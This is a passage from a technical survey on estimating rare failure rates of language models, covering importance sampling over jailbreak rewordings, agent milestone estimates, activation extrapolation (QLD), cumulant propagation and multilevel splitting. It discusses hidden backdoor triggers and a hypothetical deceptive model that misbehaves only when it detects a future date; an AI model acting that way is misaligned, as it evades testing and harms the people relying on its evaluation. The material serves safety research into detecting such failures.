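They list six cases, covering two requests on three models, and compare each original request with its most harmful rewording. The smallest relative increase was from 2.0 × 10^-4 to 0.45, a factor of about 2,000. Another was from 1.3 × 10^-7 to 0.28, a factor of about 2 million. The exact factors are doubtful because many of the starting values are far too small to check with the 10,000 ordinary samples used elsewhere in the study. Choosing the highest of 25 estimates also tends to select an overestimate.

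A check with ordinary sampling avoids both problems. For 100 of the requests, Angell and colleagues drew 100 outputs for the original and for the rewording with the highest estimate. The table gives the share of requests with at least one harmful output.

| Model | Original wording | Most harmful rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

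The effect is real, but part of it may be because some of the published rewordings leave out details that made the harmful purpose clear.

Neither the original wording nor the worst rewording gives the failure rate in use. If users in the case that rose to 0.28 chose equally among the 26 wordings, the average rate would be at least 0.28/26, or about 1%. That minimum is about 80,000 times the estimate for the original wording and 1/26 of the estimate for the worst one.

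### Turning a search into an estimator

Wu and Hilton reply that any method for finding failures can become an importance sampling method if one can compute the ratio p(x)/q(x), and they give MHIS as their example.

For example, the search on models A and B keeps a token unless another scores higher, so it returns each of model A's 10^24 failing prompts with the same probability, 10^-24. Each of these prompts has an original probability of 10^-30, so its importance weight is 10^-6, which is model A's failure rate. For model B, the weight is 10^-30/10^-21, or 10^-9, which is model B's failure rate, even though the search succeeds equally often on both models.

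The conversion requires three conditions:

1. One can compute p(x), the original probability of each input found.
2. One can compute q(x), the probability that the search returns that input, at least up to a constant (as in MHIS).
3. The search can reach every region of failing inputs.

The search no longer meets the third condition if we change it to settle ties by taking the tied token that comes first in the vocabulary. It then returns the same failing prompt every time, so q(x) is 1 and the weight is 10^-30 for both models. Repeated runs give the same estimate, but it is too low by a factor of 10^24 for model A and 10^21 for model B.

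Whether an attack meets the first condition depends mainly on the input distribution. No attack meets it if the developer has only a log of users' prompts. Some attacks produce strings no user would type. A realistic formula will give those strings almost no probability, so they contribute almost nothing to μ, even though they reveal a real weakness. The table applies the other two conditions to common kinds of attack.

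| Attack | Can one compute q(x)? | Can it reach every failing region? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of known jailbreaks | Yes | No, only the prompts on the list |
| Human testers | No | No, only what they think of trying |
| Gradient search for one working prompt | Rarely, since many paths can lead to the same prompt | Usually not |
| Random variations of one request | Often | No, only versions of that request |
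| Language model that writes each attack in one pass | Yes, with access to its token probabilities | In principle, if it never gives a token zero probability |
| Language model that revises its attack after each reply | Rarely, since many earlier drafts can lead to the same prompt | In principle, on the same condition |

A language model that writes attacks in one pass is the best candidate, though under-coverage is still a risk.

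### Estimates from assisted agent runs

Similar problems arose in early work on agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Phuong and colleagues had proposed two ways to estimate how often an agent would complete a task at which it rarely succeeds. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues tested both methods in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024). They used tasks that the agents could sometimes complete, so that they could compare the estimates with the success rate over 100 full runs of each task.

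The milestone method divides a task into steps that the agent must complete in order. Each trial starts the agent at one step as if it had completed the earlier ones, and the estimated probability of completing the task is the product of the steps' success rates. This is close to multilevel splitting. When Højmark and colleagues counted a run as a success only if it passed every milestone in order, the true rate fell outside the method's 97.5% confidence interval for only one task. When they judged runs by the final answer alone, the true rate fell outside the interval for seven of the ten tasks, and the estimates were consistently too low. Agents could reach the answer by routes that skipped a milestone, which the estimates left out.

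The other method, expert best-of-N, samples several possible next actions and ranks them by their probability under the model. A human expert takes the first one that seems to make progress. If that action is ranked i-th, the method multiplies the estimate by 1/(i(i + 1)). Højmark and colleagues point out that the correct factor is the importance weight p/q. When almost any action would make progress, the correct factor is close to 1, but the method uses at most 1/2, so after ten such steps the estimate is at most about one in a thousand. In the tests, the estimates were consistently too low and had little correlation with the true rates.

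Højmark and colleagues recommended trying established rare-event methods such as weighted ensemble sampling, which Liu and colleagues later applied to language models. A later paper, *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026), examines what milestone tests imply when an agent can try repeatedly. It gives the example of an agent that fails all ten trials at each of four milestones. At 97.5% confidence, this record is still consistent with a success probability of about 8.8% at every milestone, or about 6 in 100,000 for four successes in a row.

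If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the record implies that the agent's chance of finishing stays below 1% for at least 169 attempts, where an attempt is one try at one milestone. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same record supports that bound for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent can't finish by another route, the assumption that failed in Højmark and colleagues' tests. They also assume that the agent does no better in use than it did from the prepared starting points, and the milestone tests don't check this.

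### Estimating a rate without finding a failure

Researchers can sometimes estimate a failure rate without finding a single failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any input into 256 bits that look random. Finding an input that produces one particular output would take about 10^77 tries, so importance sampling would return zero. Splitting wouldn't help either, because it still has to find positive samples, as the Alignment Research Center notes. But treating the output as random gives a probability of 2^-256, or about 10^-77, without any search.

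This estimate is accurate only if the input distribution is broad enough. For random 512-bit inputs, about 2^256 inputs lead to each output, and the estimate is nearly exact if the hash behaves like a random function. If the distribution contains only a billion inputs, almost every output has probability zero, and 2^-256 is correct only as an average over all outputs.

Someone may also be able to cause a failure on purpose even when its rate is tiny. They could choose an input, compute its hash, and build a model that fails only when its input has that hash. They could then trigger the failure whenever they liked, although it would happen on only about one in 10^77 random inputs.

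The calculation for the hash assumes that its output bits behave like independent coin flips. SHA-256 was designed to make this a good approximation, but there is no such guarantee for a language model. Estimating the model's failure rate without a failing example requires some other assumption about how its internal values are distributed.

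## Fitting a distribution to activations

Wu and Hilton tested two methods that make such an assumption, on the same benchmark they used for ITGIS and MHIS. Both methods run the model on ordinary prompts, fit a probability distribution to its logits or final activations, and calculate how much of the distribution's probability lies where the target token t has the highest logit. Neither has to find a prompt that produces t. Wu and Hilton call this approach activation extrapolation.

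### Gaussian Logit Difference

The simpler method, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), was intended only as a baseline. For each prompt, it subtracts the largest logit of any token from the logit of t. The difference is zero when t has the largest logit and negative otherwise. GLD estimates the mean m and standard deviation s of this difference from 65,536 prompts, treats the difference as normally distributed, and computes the probability that it is zero or more. If m is −12 and s is 2.4, zero is 5 standard deviations above the mean, and the estimate is 2.87 × 10^-7.

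The estimate depends on the normal curve being accurate in a range that the sample barely reaches. A logistic distribution is also symmetrical and bell-shaped, but it has fatter tails. With the same mean and standard deviation, it would give a probability of 1.2 × 10^-4, about 400 times the normal estimate.

The version that Wu and Hilton actually tested has a slightly different form:

μ-hat = exp(−(a·m/(s + ε))² + b) + c.

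The exponential has the shape of the normal density, which closely follows the tail probability far from the mean. However, Wu and Hilton fitted a, b, c and ε to the reference probabilities, so this form has the same drawback as their fitted correction. The formula also becomes a constant when a is zero, so GLD could hardly do much worse than the best constant. Its average loss was only 3% to 5% lower than that of the best constant.

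### Quadratic Logit Decomposition

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) uses the whole final activation, which is a vector of 512 numbers in these models. It produces an estimate without any fitted constants, although Wu and Hilton applied their usual correction before scoring it. It runs as follows:

1. Draw n prompts from p, run the model on each, and record the final activation v.
2. Whiten the activations, which means changing coordinates so that every coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1 and no two are correlated. With m now the mean activation and A a matrix for which AAᵀ is the covariance matrix, the whitened activation is u = A⁻¹(v − m).
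3. Find the shortest whitened vector for which t has the highest logit, and call its direction d.
4. Split each sample u into a part a along d and a part b perpendicular to d.
5. Combine every a with every b, including those from different prompts, to get n² synthetic activations.
6. Return the share of synthetic activations for which t has the highest logit.

A budget of 65,536 prompts gives 65,536², or about 4.3 billion, synthetic activations, the same as the number of real prompts used to compute the reference probabilities. Wu and Hilton chose this budget partly so that its square would be large enough to estimate a probability of 10^-9.

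### Why the acceptance region is convex

Testing 4.3 billion combinations one by one would take far longer than collecting the samples. QLD avoids this because each logit is a linear function of the final activation. The activations that give t a higher logit than one particular other token therefore form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. For t to have the highest logit, the activation must lie in all 48,261 such half-spaces, one for each other token. Their overlap is the acceptance region, and it is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

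If b is fixed and a varies, the synthetic activation moves along a straight line. By convexity, the values of a for which t is the output form a single interval, which may be empty. Each other token sets a limit on a, and the tightest limits are the ends of the interval. After sorting the values of a, the program can count those in the interval with about 16 comparisons for each end. It does this for each of the 65,536 values of b.

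Convexity also helps find the shortest accepting vector. The search repeatedly picks a token whose logit is at least as high as t's and moves the vector the shortest distance that makes the two logits equal. Whenever t has the highest logit, the search shortens the vector by 1% and continues. Parulekar and Liu fixed a bug in the public code for this step and report that QLD then scored better than in Wu and Hilton's results. Wu and Hilton had expected such bugs to make no difference.

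QLD can reuse the same activations for every target token. On one of the three models, Parulekar and Liu measured about 1.3 seconds per token for QLD, compared with 72 seconds for ITGIS and 132 for MHIS. The QLD figure excludes the time spent collecting activations, which is shared across tokens. But the sorting trick works only for events that are convex in the final activation, so it doesn't apply to a judge's verdict on a long answer.

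### How the two parts must share the event

The n² combinations are less informative than n² independent samples. To show this, Wu and Hilton treat a and b as independent standard normal variables and vary how much each contributes to the event. The table applies their formulas to an event with probability μ = 10^-8. Here c is about 5.61, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with that probability.

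| t wins when | Split | Samples for a reliably nonzero estimate | At μ = 10^-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b > c√2 | Even | about μ^(−1/2) | 10,000 |
| a + 2b > c√5 | Uneven | about μ^(−5/9) | 28,000 |
| a > c | None | about 1/μ | 100 million |

With 10,000 samples, the expected number of accepted combinations is 1 in all three cases. When there is no split, acceptance depends on a alone. About one run in 10,000 contains a large enough a, and all 10,000 combinations that include it are accepted. Every other run returns zero, as naive sampling would. With an even split, a and b each need to be only about 4, and they can come from different prompts.

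In the real method, b has 511 dimensions and a has one, so for most directions the event would depend almost entirely on b. The shortest accepting vector is a sensible choice of direction because it is the most probable accepting activation if the whitened activations are normally distributed. But QLD is no better than naive sampling if the event depends on a alone. This would happen if t had only one rival, because the acceptance region would then be a single half-space and its shortest vector would be perpendicular to the boundary. QLD can do better here only because t has many rivals, so the event also depends on b.

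### Results on the benchmark

The table gives the mean Itakura–Saito loss over the eight input distributions, after the fitted correction.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |

QLD's loss was 32% lower than that of the best constant prediction on the smallest model but only 18% lower on the largest, and ITGIS and MHIS both had lower mean losses than QLD on every model. QLD's performance also depended heavily on the prompts. On the 4-layer model, it did well on English words, with a loss of 1.57, but did worse than even GLD on hexadecimal characters, capitalized word pieces and the icl prompts.

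Wu and Hilton also ran QLD with many more samples than the standard budget. Its accuracy improved at first, then levelled off below that of the importance sampling methods. An uneven split adds only random error, which enough samples would remove, so they attribute the remaining error to bias from treating a and b as independent.

### Uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other

Whitening makes a and b uncorrelated, but this guarantees independence only under stronger conditions, such as the activations being jointly normal. For example, suppose a and b are both ±1 on 999 prompts in 1,000 and both ±10 on the other one, with signs chosen independently at random. The random signs make a and b uncorrelated, but they aren't independent, because whenever one is ±10, the other is too.

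If t wins when both are +10, the true probability is 1 in 4,000. Recombining the parts gives 1 in 4 million, which is 1,000 times too low. If t instead wins when a is +10 and b is +1 or −1, the true probability is zero, but recombining gives about 1 in 2,000. The same mistaken assumption can make an estimate too low or too high, depending on the event.

Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, gives a more extreme case, which he credits to Mark Xu. One can estimate the number of valid Sudoku grids by starting with the grids whose nine 3 × 3 blocks are all correct, then treating the row and column rules as independent. This gives about 15,000 grids, but the true number is about 7 × 10^21.

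Mathematicians still often get good answers this way. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) studies this kind of reasoning, which treats quantities as independent by default but allows for correction. The paper's main open problem is whether any formal procedure can accept the sound uses without also accepting spurious ones. QLD applies the presumption once, to a and b, and has no step for correcting it.

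### Why QLD tends to overestimate

Parulekar and Liu found that QLD mostly overestimates, especially for the rarest tokens. They attribute this to heavy tails in the activations, where extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution even after whitening. They observed the direction of the error but didn't derive it. The second case in the example above suggests a possible reason. For t to win, a must be large and b must not favour a rival too strongly. If prompts with an extreme a also tend to have an extreme b, a rival will often win on those prompts. But QLD also combines the extreme a with ordinary values of b.

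The recombined activations may also be impossible for the model to produce. Just before computing the logits, the model rescales each activation in a step called layer normalization, which constrains the values it can take. A mixture of parts from two prompts may not satisfy that constraint. Parulekar and Liu's own splitting method avoids this problem by using activations from before layer normalization.

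The errors can be very large. On the 1-layer model, Parulekar and Liu report a mean loss of 139 at α = 1.5, their symmetric setting, for tokens with a reference probability below about 5 × 10^-9. An estimator that always overestimated by a factor of about 5,000 would have the same loss. For tokens above about 5 × 10^-7, the equivalent factor is about 80. Wu and Hilton's correction can hide much of this error, because raising the estimates to a fitted power removes an error that grows steadily with rarity.

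Repeating the estimate wouldn't reveal the problem. Parulekar and Liu ran QLD five times on each of 264 targets, and in each setting the runs for a typical token differed by about 10% or less. The average error varied much more across tokens, with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 1.8 orders of magnitude.

QLD is also unreliable as a cautious upper estimate. On hexadecimal prompts with the 2-layer model, its mean loss at α = 2 was about 14,600. Overestimates can't produce a loss that large at this setting, so QLD must have underestimated the probability of at least one token by a factor of more than 10,000.

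### The case for continuing with such methods

So far, the results favour importance sampling. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* acknowledges that the Alignment Research Center's experiments with methods of this kind hadn't surpassed importance sampling baselines. The gap may be larger than the benchmark shows, because the center didn't try more advanced sampling methods, such as Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo, which it says might have done better than ITGIS and MHIS.

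GLD and QLD already have one practical advantage because they need only samples from p, not a formula for p(x). A developer could therefore apply QLD to a log of users' prompts, where ITGIS and MHIS don't work.

Another argument is that a search may be hopeless for some events, as in the SHA-256 example. The Alignment Research Center describes a detector that flags an output only if it is extreme in 20 particular directions at once. If a separate feature causes each extreme value and is active on 1% of inputs, a few thousand samples would be enough to measure each feature's probability, and multiplying the 20 probabilities gives 10^-40. QLD can't produce estimates nearly that low, because it divides the activation into only two parts and its smallest nonzero estimate is 1/n², or about 2 × 10^-10. Using more parts would allow lower estimates but require more independence assumptions, and the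 one that QLD makes already causes large errors.

Wu and Hilton are also interested in training a model to lower its estimated probability of a bad output. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding inputs that cause the output and training on them, which is ordinary adversarial training. Activation extrapolation would be a new method that doesn't need those inputs. QLD would first have to be modified, because its estimate is a count, which small changes to the model usually leave unchanged. Training might also exploit the estimator's bias, lowering the estimate without making the output any rarer.

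These methods don't need a failing example, but they can still miss failures. QLD builds its synthetic activations from those of sampled prompts, which contain no information about a hidden trigger that moves the activation in a way none of them do. The methods can also count failures that no prompt would cause, since, as Parulekar and Liu point out, an extreme activation may not correspond to any actual prompt.

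Wu treats QLD as a simplified form of deductive estimation, which calculates a network's behaviour from its structure instead of generalizing from observed outputs. QLD does this only for the final matrix multiplication and uses samples to fit the distribution of the activations that enter it. Other methods carry a distribution through every layer. Parulekar and Liu cite *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) as evidence that these methods can outperform naive sampling on rare events, though so far only in networks with random weights.

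## Carrying means and variances through the layers

The simplest way to follow a distribution through a whole network is to keep only its mean and covariance. The covariance records the variance of each number and how strongly each pair varies together. Moment propagation starts with the mean and covariance of the input, calculates how each layer changes them, and fits a normal distribution to the output, without running any prompts through the network. The estimate of μ is the probability of the target event under that normal distribution.

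### The rules for one layer

A multilayer perceptron, the simplest kind of network, alternates two operations. The first multiplies the activation vector by a weight matrix W. If the vector has mean m and covariance matrix Σ, the product has mean Wm and covariance WΣWᵀ. These formulas are exact for any distribution.

The second operation applies a fixed function to each number separately. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose a single number entering a ReLU is normal with mean m and standard deviation s. Let r = m/s, and write φ and Φ for the density and cumulative probability of a standard normal. Then

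mean after the ReLU = mΦ(r) + sφ(r),

mean square after the ReLU = (m² + s²)Φ(r) + msφ(r),

and the new variance is the mean square minus the square of the mean. For two different units, a common approximation multiplies their old covariance by Φ(r₁)Φ(r₂), the product of their chances of being positive.

A ReLU's outputs aren't normally distributed, since many of them are exactly zero. But the next matrix multiplication adds up many of these outputs, and a sum of many weakly dependent numbers is close to normal. The normal approximation therefore works best when the layers are wide.

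### A normal fit with the wrong tail

Suppose two independent standard normal variables pass through ReLUs and the results are added. Each ReLU output has mean φ(0) = 0.40 and variance 0.34, so the sum has mean 0.80 and variance 0.68. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance exceeds 6 with probability 1.5 × 10^-10, but the sum exceeds 6 with probability 1.1 × 10^-5, about 75,000 times higher.

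When the sum exceeds 6, both inputs are almost always positive. The ReLUs then change nothing, so the result is the sum of two standard normals, which has variance 2. The variance of 0.68 is much lower because it also covers the three quarters of cases in which at least one input is negative. The fitted normal also gives the sum a 17% chance of being negative, although ReLU outputs never are.

### What higher cumulants repair

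Cumulants are a series of summary statistics that begins with the mean and covariance. Third-order cumulants measure how lopsided a distribution is and how units vary together in threes. For a normal distribution, every cumulant from the third order up is zero. Let z be the distance from the mean to the threshold in standard deviations, and let γ be the skewness, which is the third cumulant divided by the cube of the standard deviation. The first correction to the normal tail gives

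μ-hat = 1 − Φ(z) + (γ/6)(z² − 1)φ(z).

For the two ReLUs, γ is 1.16 and the estimate rises to 7.3 × 10^-9, which is about 50 times closer but still 1,500 times too low. The correction works better when the sum has more units, because it is then closer to a normal distribution. The table compares sums of 2 and 256 independent ReLU outputs.

| Units added | Threshold above the mean | True probability | Normal fit | With third cumulant |
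|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 standard deviations | 1.9 × 10^-3 | 3.2 × 10^-5 | 4.2 × 10^-4 |
| 2 | 6.3 standard deviations | 1.1 × 10^-5 | 1.5 × 10^-10 | 7.3 × 10^-9 |
| 256 | 4 standard deviations | 7.8 × 10^-5 | 3.2 × 10^-5 | 6.6 × 10^-5 |
| 256 | 6.3 standard deviations | 3.7 × 10^-9 | 1.5 × 10^-10 | 7.8 × 10^-10 |

(The true values for 256 units come from a saddlepoint approximation, a more accurate way to calculate the tail of a sum.)

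With 256 units, using the third cumulant brings the estimate to within about 15% of the true value at 4 standard deviations, but at 6.3 standard deviations the estimate is still too low by a factor of nearly five.

The memory and computation required grow quickly with the order of the cumulants. A layer of 256 units has 65,536 second-order cumulants, about 17 million third-order ones and about 4.3 billion fourth-order ones, although many are equal by symmetry. Carrying the order-k cumulants of a layer of n units through one matrix multiplication takes roughly n^(k+1) arithmetic operations, up to a constant factor.

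### The matching sampling principle

Christiano, Neyman and Xu introduced cumulant propagation in 2022, in their work on the presumption of independence. Each further order of cumulants accounts for another kind of dependence, and the method assumes there is none beyond the last order it tracks. Tracking more orders therefore relaxes this assumption gradually, which isn't possible with QLD.

In 2024, Mark Xu described how the Alignment Research Center hoped to use such methods to estimate failure rates. He treats the model and the judge as one network that outputs 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. One then chooses a family of distributions for each layer and a rule for computing each layer's distribution from the previous one. Moment propagation uses normal distributions. Another proposal describes each activation as a sum of features with independent random strengths and chooses the features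 that best fit the distribution. But the features that fit best overall could leave out the one that matters most. Xu's example is a "lethality" feature, which might be informative about catastrophes but almost useless for describing typical inputs.

By 2025, the center had adopted a more specific goal, the matching sampling principle. In his talk, Hilton described it as the conjecture that if random sampling can estimate a quantity, some mechanistic algorithm can estimate it just as well. "Mechanistic" has no formal definition here, but it roughly means that the algorithm may generalize from one input to another only if it has identified a reason they should behave alike.

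In an example from *Competing with sampling*, an algorithm has a rough argument that a network's average output is 0, then runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic algorithm would have to answer 100/2ⁿ, because it has found no structural reason why the other inputs should also give 1.

In the formal version, the algorithm also receives an explanation of the network, a string that is no longer than roughly the list of the network's weights and need not make sense to a human. In the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times, the algorithm must produce an estimate whose squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the output, which is what 1/ε² random samples would achieve. To stop the explanation from simply stating the answer, the principle divides the input into two parts and requires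 the algorithm to estimate the average output over one part for a randomly chosen value of the other.

The argument for the principle is that sampling ignores the network's structure, so an algorithm that uses this structure should do at least as well. But the algorithm may first need to be told what the structure is. Hilton's example is a backdoor, a hidden trigger built into a model, which an algorithm may be unable to find efficiently by itself. The center therefore also proposes a version in which a second algorithm builds the explanation while the network trains. If this worked, it would roughly double the computation needed for training.

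### Results for random networks

The center's paper *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* proves a result of this kind for multilayer perceptrons with random weights. Every layer has n units, the weights are independent normals with variance 2/n, and the inputs are independent standard normals. The algorithm receives the weights of one particular network and estimates that network's mean output.

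For a network of width n, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of order ε². The theorem is that cumulant propagation can match this for any fixed number of layers. If ε² is at most of order 1/n², storing the cumulants more compactly reduces the time to order n/ε², which is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to n. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions, so it does not apply to ReLU, which was used in the main experiments.

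Tracking cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error of order 1/n^K, but only with two adjustments. In a wide random network, the covariance between two different units is small, typically of order 1/√n or less, whereas a unit's own variance doesn't shrink with width. An approximation that works for pairs of units can therefore be poor for a single unit. The method calculates the single-unit quantities separately and, when K is odd, tracks one extra number from the next order. Without these adjustments, the error no longer fell as the network got wider.

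They tested ReLU networks of width 256 against reference values from 2^34 (about 17 billion) samples. For the same number of arithmetic operations, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers (those between input and output) and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. The researchers conjecture that the error grows at most in proportion to (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers. Sampling does not get worse with depth in this way. The advantage over sampling is also generally smaller when measured by running time, partly because some steps of the current code are inefficient.

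The rare-event experiments used networks with four hidden layers and replaced the last ReLU with a function that is 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the mean output is a probability. Tracking cumulants up to the third order took about as much computation as 5,695 samples. At probabilities of about 2 in a million, 100 times lower than 1 in 5,695, the relative error was under 30%. By the counting formula, naive sampling would need about 6 million samples to match that. Cumulant propagation remained the best method until probabilities fell to about 2 in 100 million. At the lowest probabilities, no method did much better than always answering zero.

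The comparison also included a normal distribution fitted to sampled values, which is similar to GLD. It did about as well as propagating only the mean and variance, which suggests that most of the error came from leaving out the higher cumulants, as in the example of two ReLUs. Estimating the third cumulant from the samples too improved the results, but propagating it through the network was even more accurate.

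None of this covers trained transformers, as Parulekar and Liu point out. The inputs are normally distributed vectors rather than text, and the networks have no attention layers, which let a transformer combine information from different tokens. *Competing with sampling* lists even transformers with random weights as an open question.

The center has also worked on a problem closer to the token benchmark, where the final activation must lie in the overlap of many half-spaces. Its algorithm for estimating the probability of landing in such an overlap is competitive with sampling when the half-spaces have random directions. The algorithm adds one half-space at a time and keeps a polynomial approximation to the overlap so far. The center hasn't solved the problem for language models, where training determines the half-spaces.

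### Training against an estimate

Unlike QLD's estimate, a propagated estimate changes smoothly with the network's weights, so gradient descent can lower it. The Alignment Research Center describes a scheme in which one part adjusts the input distribution to make failures more likely, while the other adjusts the model to make them less likely. Ordinary adversarial training is the special case in which the distribution contains only prompts that someone has found.

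If none of the samples fail, naive sampling gives no useful gradient for this, but a propagated estimate still does. In the two-ReLU example, reducing the mean of the sum by 0.1 would cut the normal estimate by more than half, even if no sampled sum came near 6.

Changing the dates on some newspaper articles might not fool the model that misbehaves once it detects that the year is 2032, because other details would be inconsistent. Hilton suggests randomizing details that the testers don't know, such as the president's name, in the hope that some combination would convince the model. Suppose three neurons each check one clue, and the model misbehaves if all three are active. If each is active on one prompt in a thousand, independently of the others, the estimated probability of failure is one in a billion. Training could then lower this estimate without anyone finding a prompt that activates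 all three.

This would require an estimator that finds such structure in a trained model. Hilton acknowledged that the center hadn't shown mechanistic methods can match sampling in realistic transformers. The estimator would also have to handle long sampled outputs and calls to outside programs, which he agreed "sounds kind of scarily ambitious".

So far, the researchers have tested training against a propagated estimate only on a very small scale. They trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, both with four hidden layers. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training with sampled inputs. One possible reason is that the guarantees apply only to random weights, and weights are no longer random after training. Another is that a propagated estimate is biased, whereas the random errors in sampled estimates can partly cancel over many training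 steps. The experiment measured average imitation error, so it doesn't show that the method can reduce rare failures.

As with QLD, training might exploit the estimate's bias. In the ReLU example, suppose training replaces the sum of two outputs with a single output multiplied by 1.45. The normal estimate of the probability of exceeding 6 falls by about half, but the true probability rises by nearly 60%.

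### Dependence that a model has learned

Units in a wide random network are only weakly correlated, but training can make them strongly dependent. Suppose one unit receives a standard normal x and another receives −x. The approximate rule gives their ReLU outputs a covariance of −0.25, but the true covariance is −0.16. As a result, the rule gives the sum of the two outputs, which is |x|, a variance of 0.18, half the true value. An exact covariance formula would fix this case.

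The Alignment Research Center credits a harder example to Thomas Read. A complicated function h gives 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest, with no apparent pattern. One layer computes h(x) and passes it on together with x. The next layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two values match, which they always do. A layer-by-layer estimate does not account for the connection between x and the first layer's value of h(x), so it gives the match a probability of one half. If a failure required 20 such matches, each with a different function, it would happen every time, but its estimated probability would be about one in a million.

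The center considers layer-by-layer modelling fundamentally flawed, partly for this reason. It suggests modelling the activations of all layers together, but this can assign a positive probability to a failure that never happens. Suppose a network would fail if two internal copies of the same number differed. The copies are always equal, but the modelled distribution may allow them to differ.

If the distribution were restricted to activations that some input really produces, any positive estimate would imply that a failing input exists. For example, suppose a network has a 50% chance of failing on exactly one of N inputs and otherwise never fails, and it is computationally infeasible to find out whether it does. A sensible estimate of its failure rate is 1/(2N), but the restriction would generally force the estimator to return zero.

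Cumulant propagation may fail on networks that have been trained even slightly. In *Competing with sampling*, the center doesn't expect the method to work for a network with two layers of weights if the second has been trained. The high-order cumulants may then be the largest, so leaving them out can make the estimate badly wrong. The researchers hope to separate the structure that training adds to the weights from the remaining randomness, probably using a record of the training process, but have left this to future work.

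### False alarms from a broad distribution

Randomizing many details can also produce strange prompts that cause a harmless model to do something the judge flags. Suppose a deceptive model's trigger appears in one prompt in a billion, and the judge wrongly flags one output in a million from any model. The overall rate of flagged outputs is then 1.001 in a million for the deceptive model and 1 in a million for a harmless one. An estimator with a 30% error couldn't distinguish the two models, and training against the estimate would mostly reduce the false alarms.

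The Alignment Research Center accepts that its approach would fail if false alarms were more common than the deceptive model's own mistakes. But it argues that catastrophic actions are so complex that a harmless model would almost never take one by accident. An estimate would then only need to be precise enough to show that the model sometimes acts catastrophically on purpose. This argument doesn't address false alarms caused by the judge, and the center says it doesn't yet know how to build a judge that catches catastrophes reliably while almost never flagging a useful, harmless model.

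## Splitting in activation, embedding and prompt space

Multilevel splitting doesn't need a model of how each layer changes a distribution, but it needs a progress score and a way to move the particles. Text provides neither directly, so three methods from 2026 work on something other than the words of the prompt. Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS) (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) moves the model's final activations. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) learns the score from embeddings, which are vectors that represent an input or a reply. RARETRAP, from *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026), moves a list of random numbers that a fixed rule turns into a prompt.

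| | GA-AMLS | SCARCE | RARETRAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle | Final activation (512 numbers) | An input, represented by its embedding | 200 numbers that determine a prompt |
| Score | Target logit minus the highest other logit | Closeness of the embedding to known failures | Length or repetitiveness of the reply |
| Moves | Gradient-guided random walk | Metropolis–Hastings | Metropolis–Hastings, one number at a time |
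| The answer refers to | A distribution fitted to activations | A stated input distribution or mix of users | Prompts that the fixed rule generates |
| Access needed | Activations and the final layer | An encoder and labelled failures | Prompts and replies only |

### GA-AMLS: moving activations

Like QLD, GA-AMLS uses whitened final activations, but it takes them from just before layer normalization. The event is a score of zero or more. The method follows subset simulation, starting with 2,000 activations sampled from those of 65,536 prompts drawn from p. Each new level is the score that the top 40% of particles reach, and every particle then takes 900 random-walk steps.

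An event with a probability of 10^-9 takes about 23 levels. The walk follows a prior π, a distribution meant to describe the model's activations. It treats the 512 whitened coordinates as independent and gives each a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped but has heavier tails than a normal. From an activation u, the walk proposes

u′ = u + h ∇log π(u) + √(2h) × standard normal noise,

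where h is the step size. It rejects any move below the current level and applies the usual Metropolis–Hastings test to the others. The gradient is that of the prior, not of the score, so it pulls particles back toward ordinary activations, and only the levels keep them near the event. The walk therefore needs no backward passes through the model.

### Unbiased for the wrong distribution

Idealized splitting gives unbiased estimates of probabilities under the distribution that its random walk preserves, which here is the prior rather than the distribution of the model's real activations. Suppose the event occurs when one coordinate exceeds 5. The Student-t variable exceeds 5 about once in 490 draws, while a standard normal does so about once in 3.5 million. Splitting could estimate either probability accurately, but it doesn't show which is closer to the true one. More particles and longer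 walks would only bring the estimate closer to the probability under the prior.

The estimate combines probabilities under the model and under the prior. The starting particles are real activations, so the first share describes the model, while the later ones describe the prior. If the probability of reaching the first level were 40% for real activations but 20% under the prior, the estimate would be twice the prior's own probability, even with perfect walks.

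Parulekar and Liu tested how much the prior matters in the 2-layer model, using 12 target tokens for each of three input distributions. On hexadecimal prompts, 92% of the estimates were at least 1,000 times too low with a normal prior. With Student-t priors, this fell to 50% at ten degrees of freedom, 8% at five and 0% at three. The prior mattered much less for the other two distributions.

The assumption of independent coordinates also matters. A sum of many independent Student-t variables is close to normal, so this prior has heavy tails along single coordinates but much thinner ones in directions that combine many of them. When Parulekar and Liu used a version of the prior in which all the coordinates tend to become extreme together, the one remaining failure among the 12 hexadecimal tokens disappeared. They found no sign that the random walk had caused the failure. Scores along the walk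 became nearly unrelated to earlier ones within tens of steps, out of 900 per level, although this check wouldn't reveal a region that no particle ever reached.

### GA-AMLS against QLD

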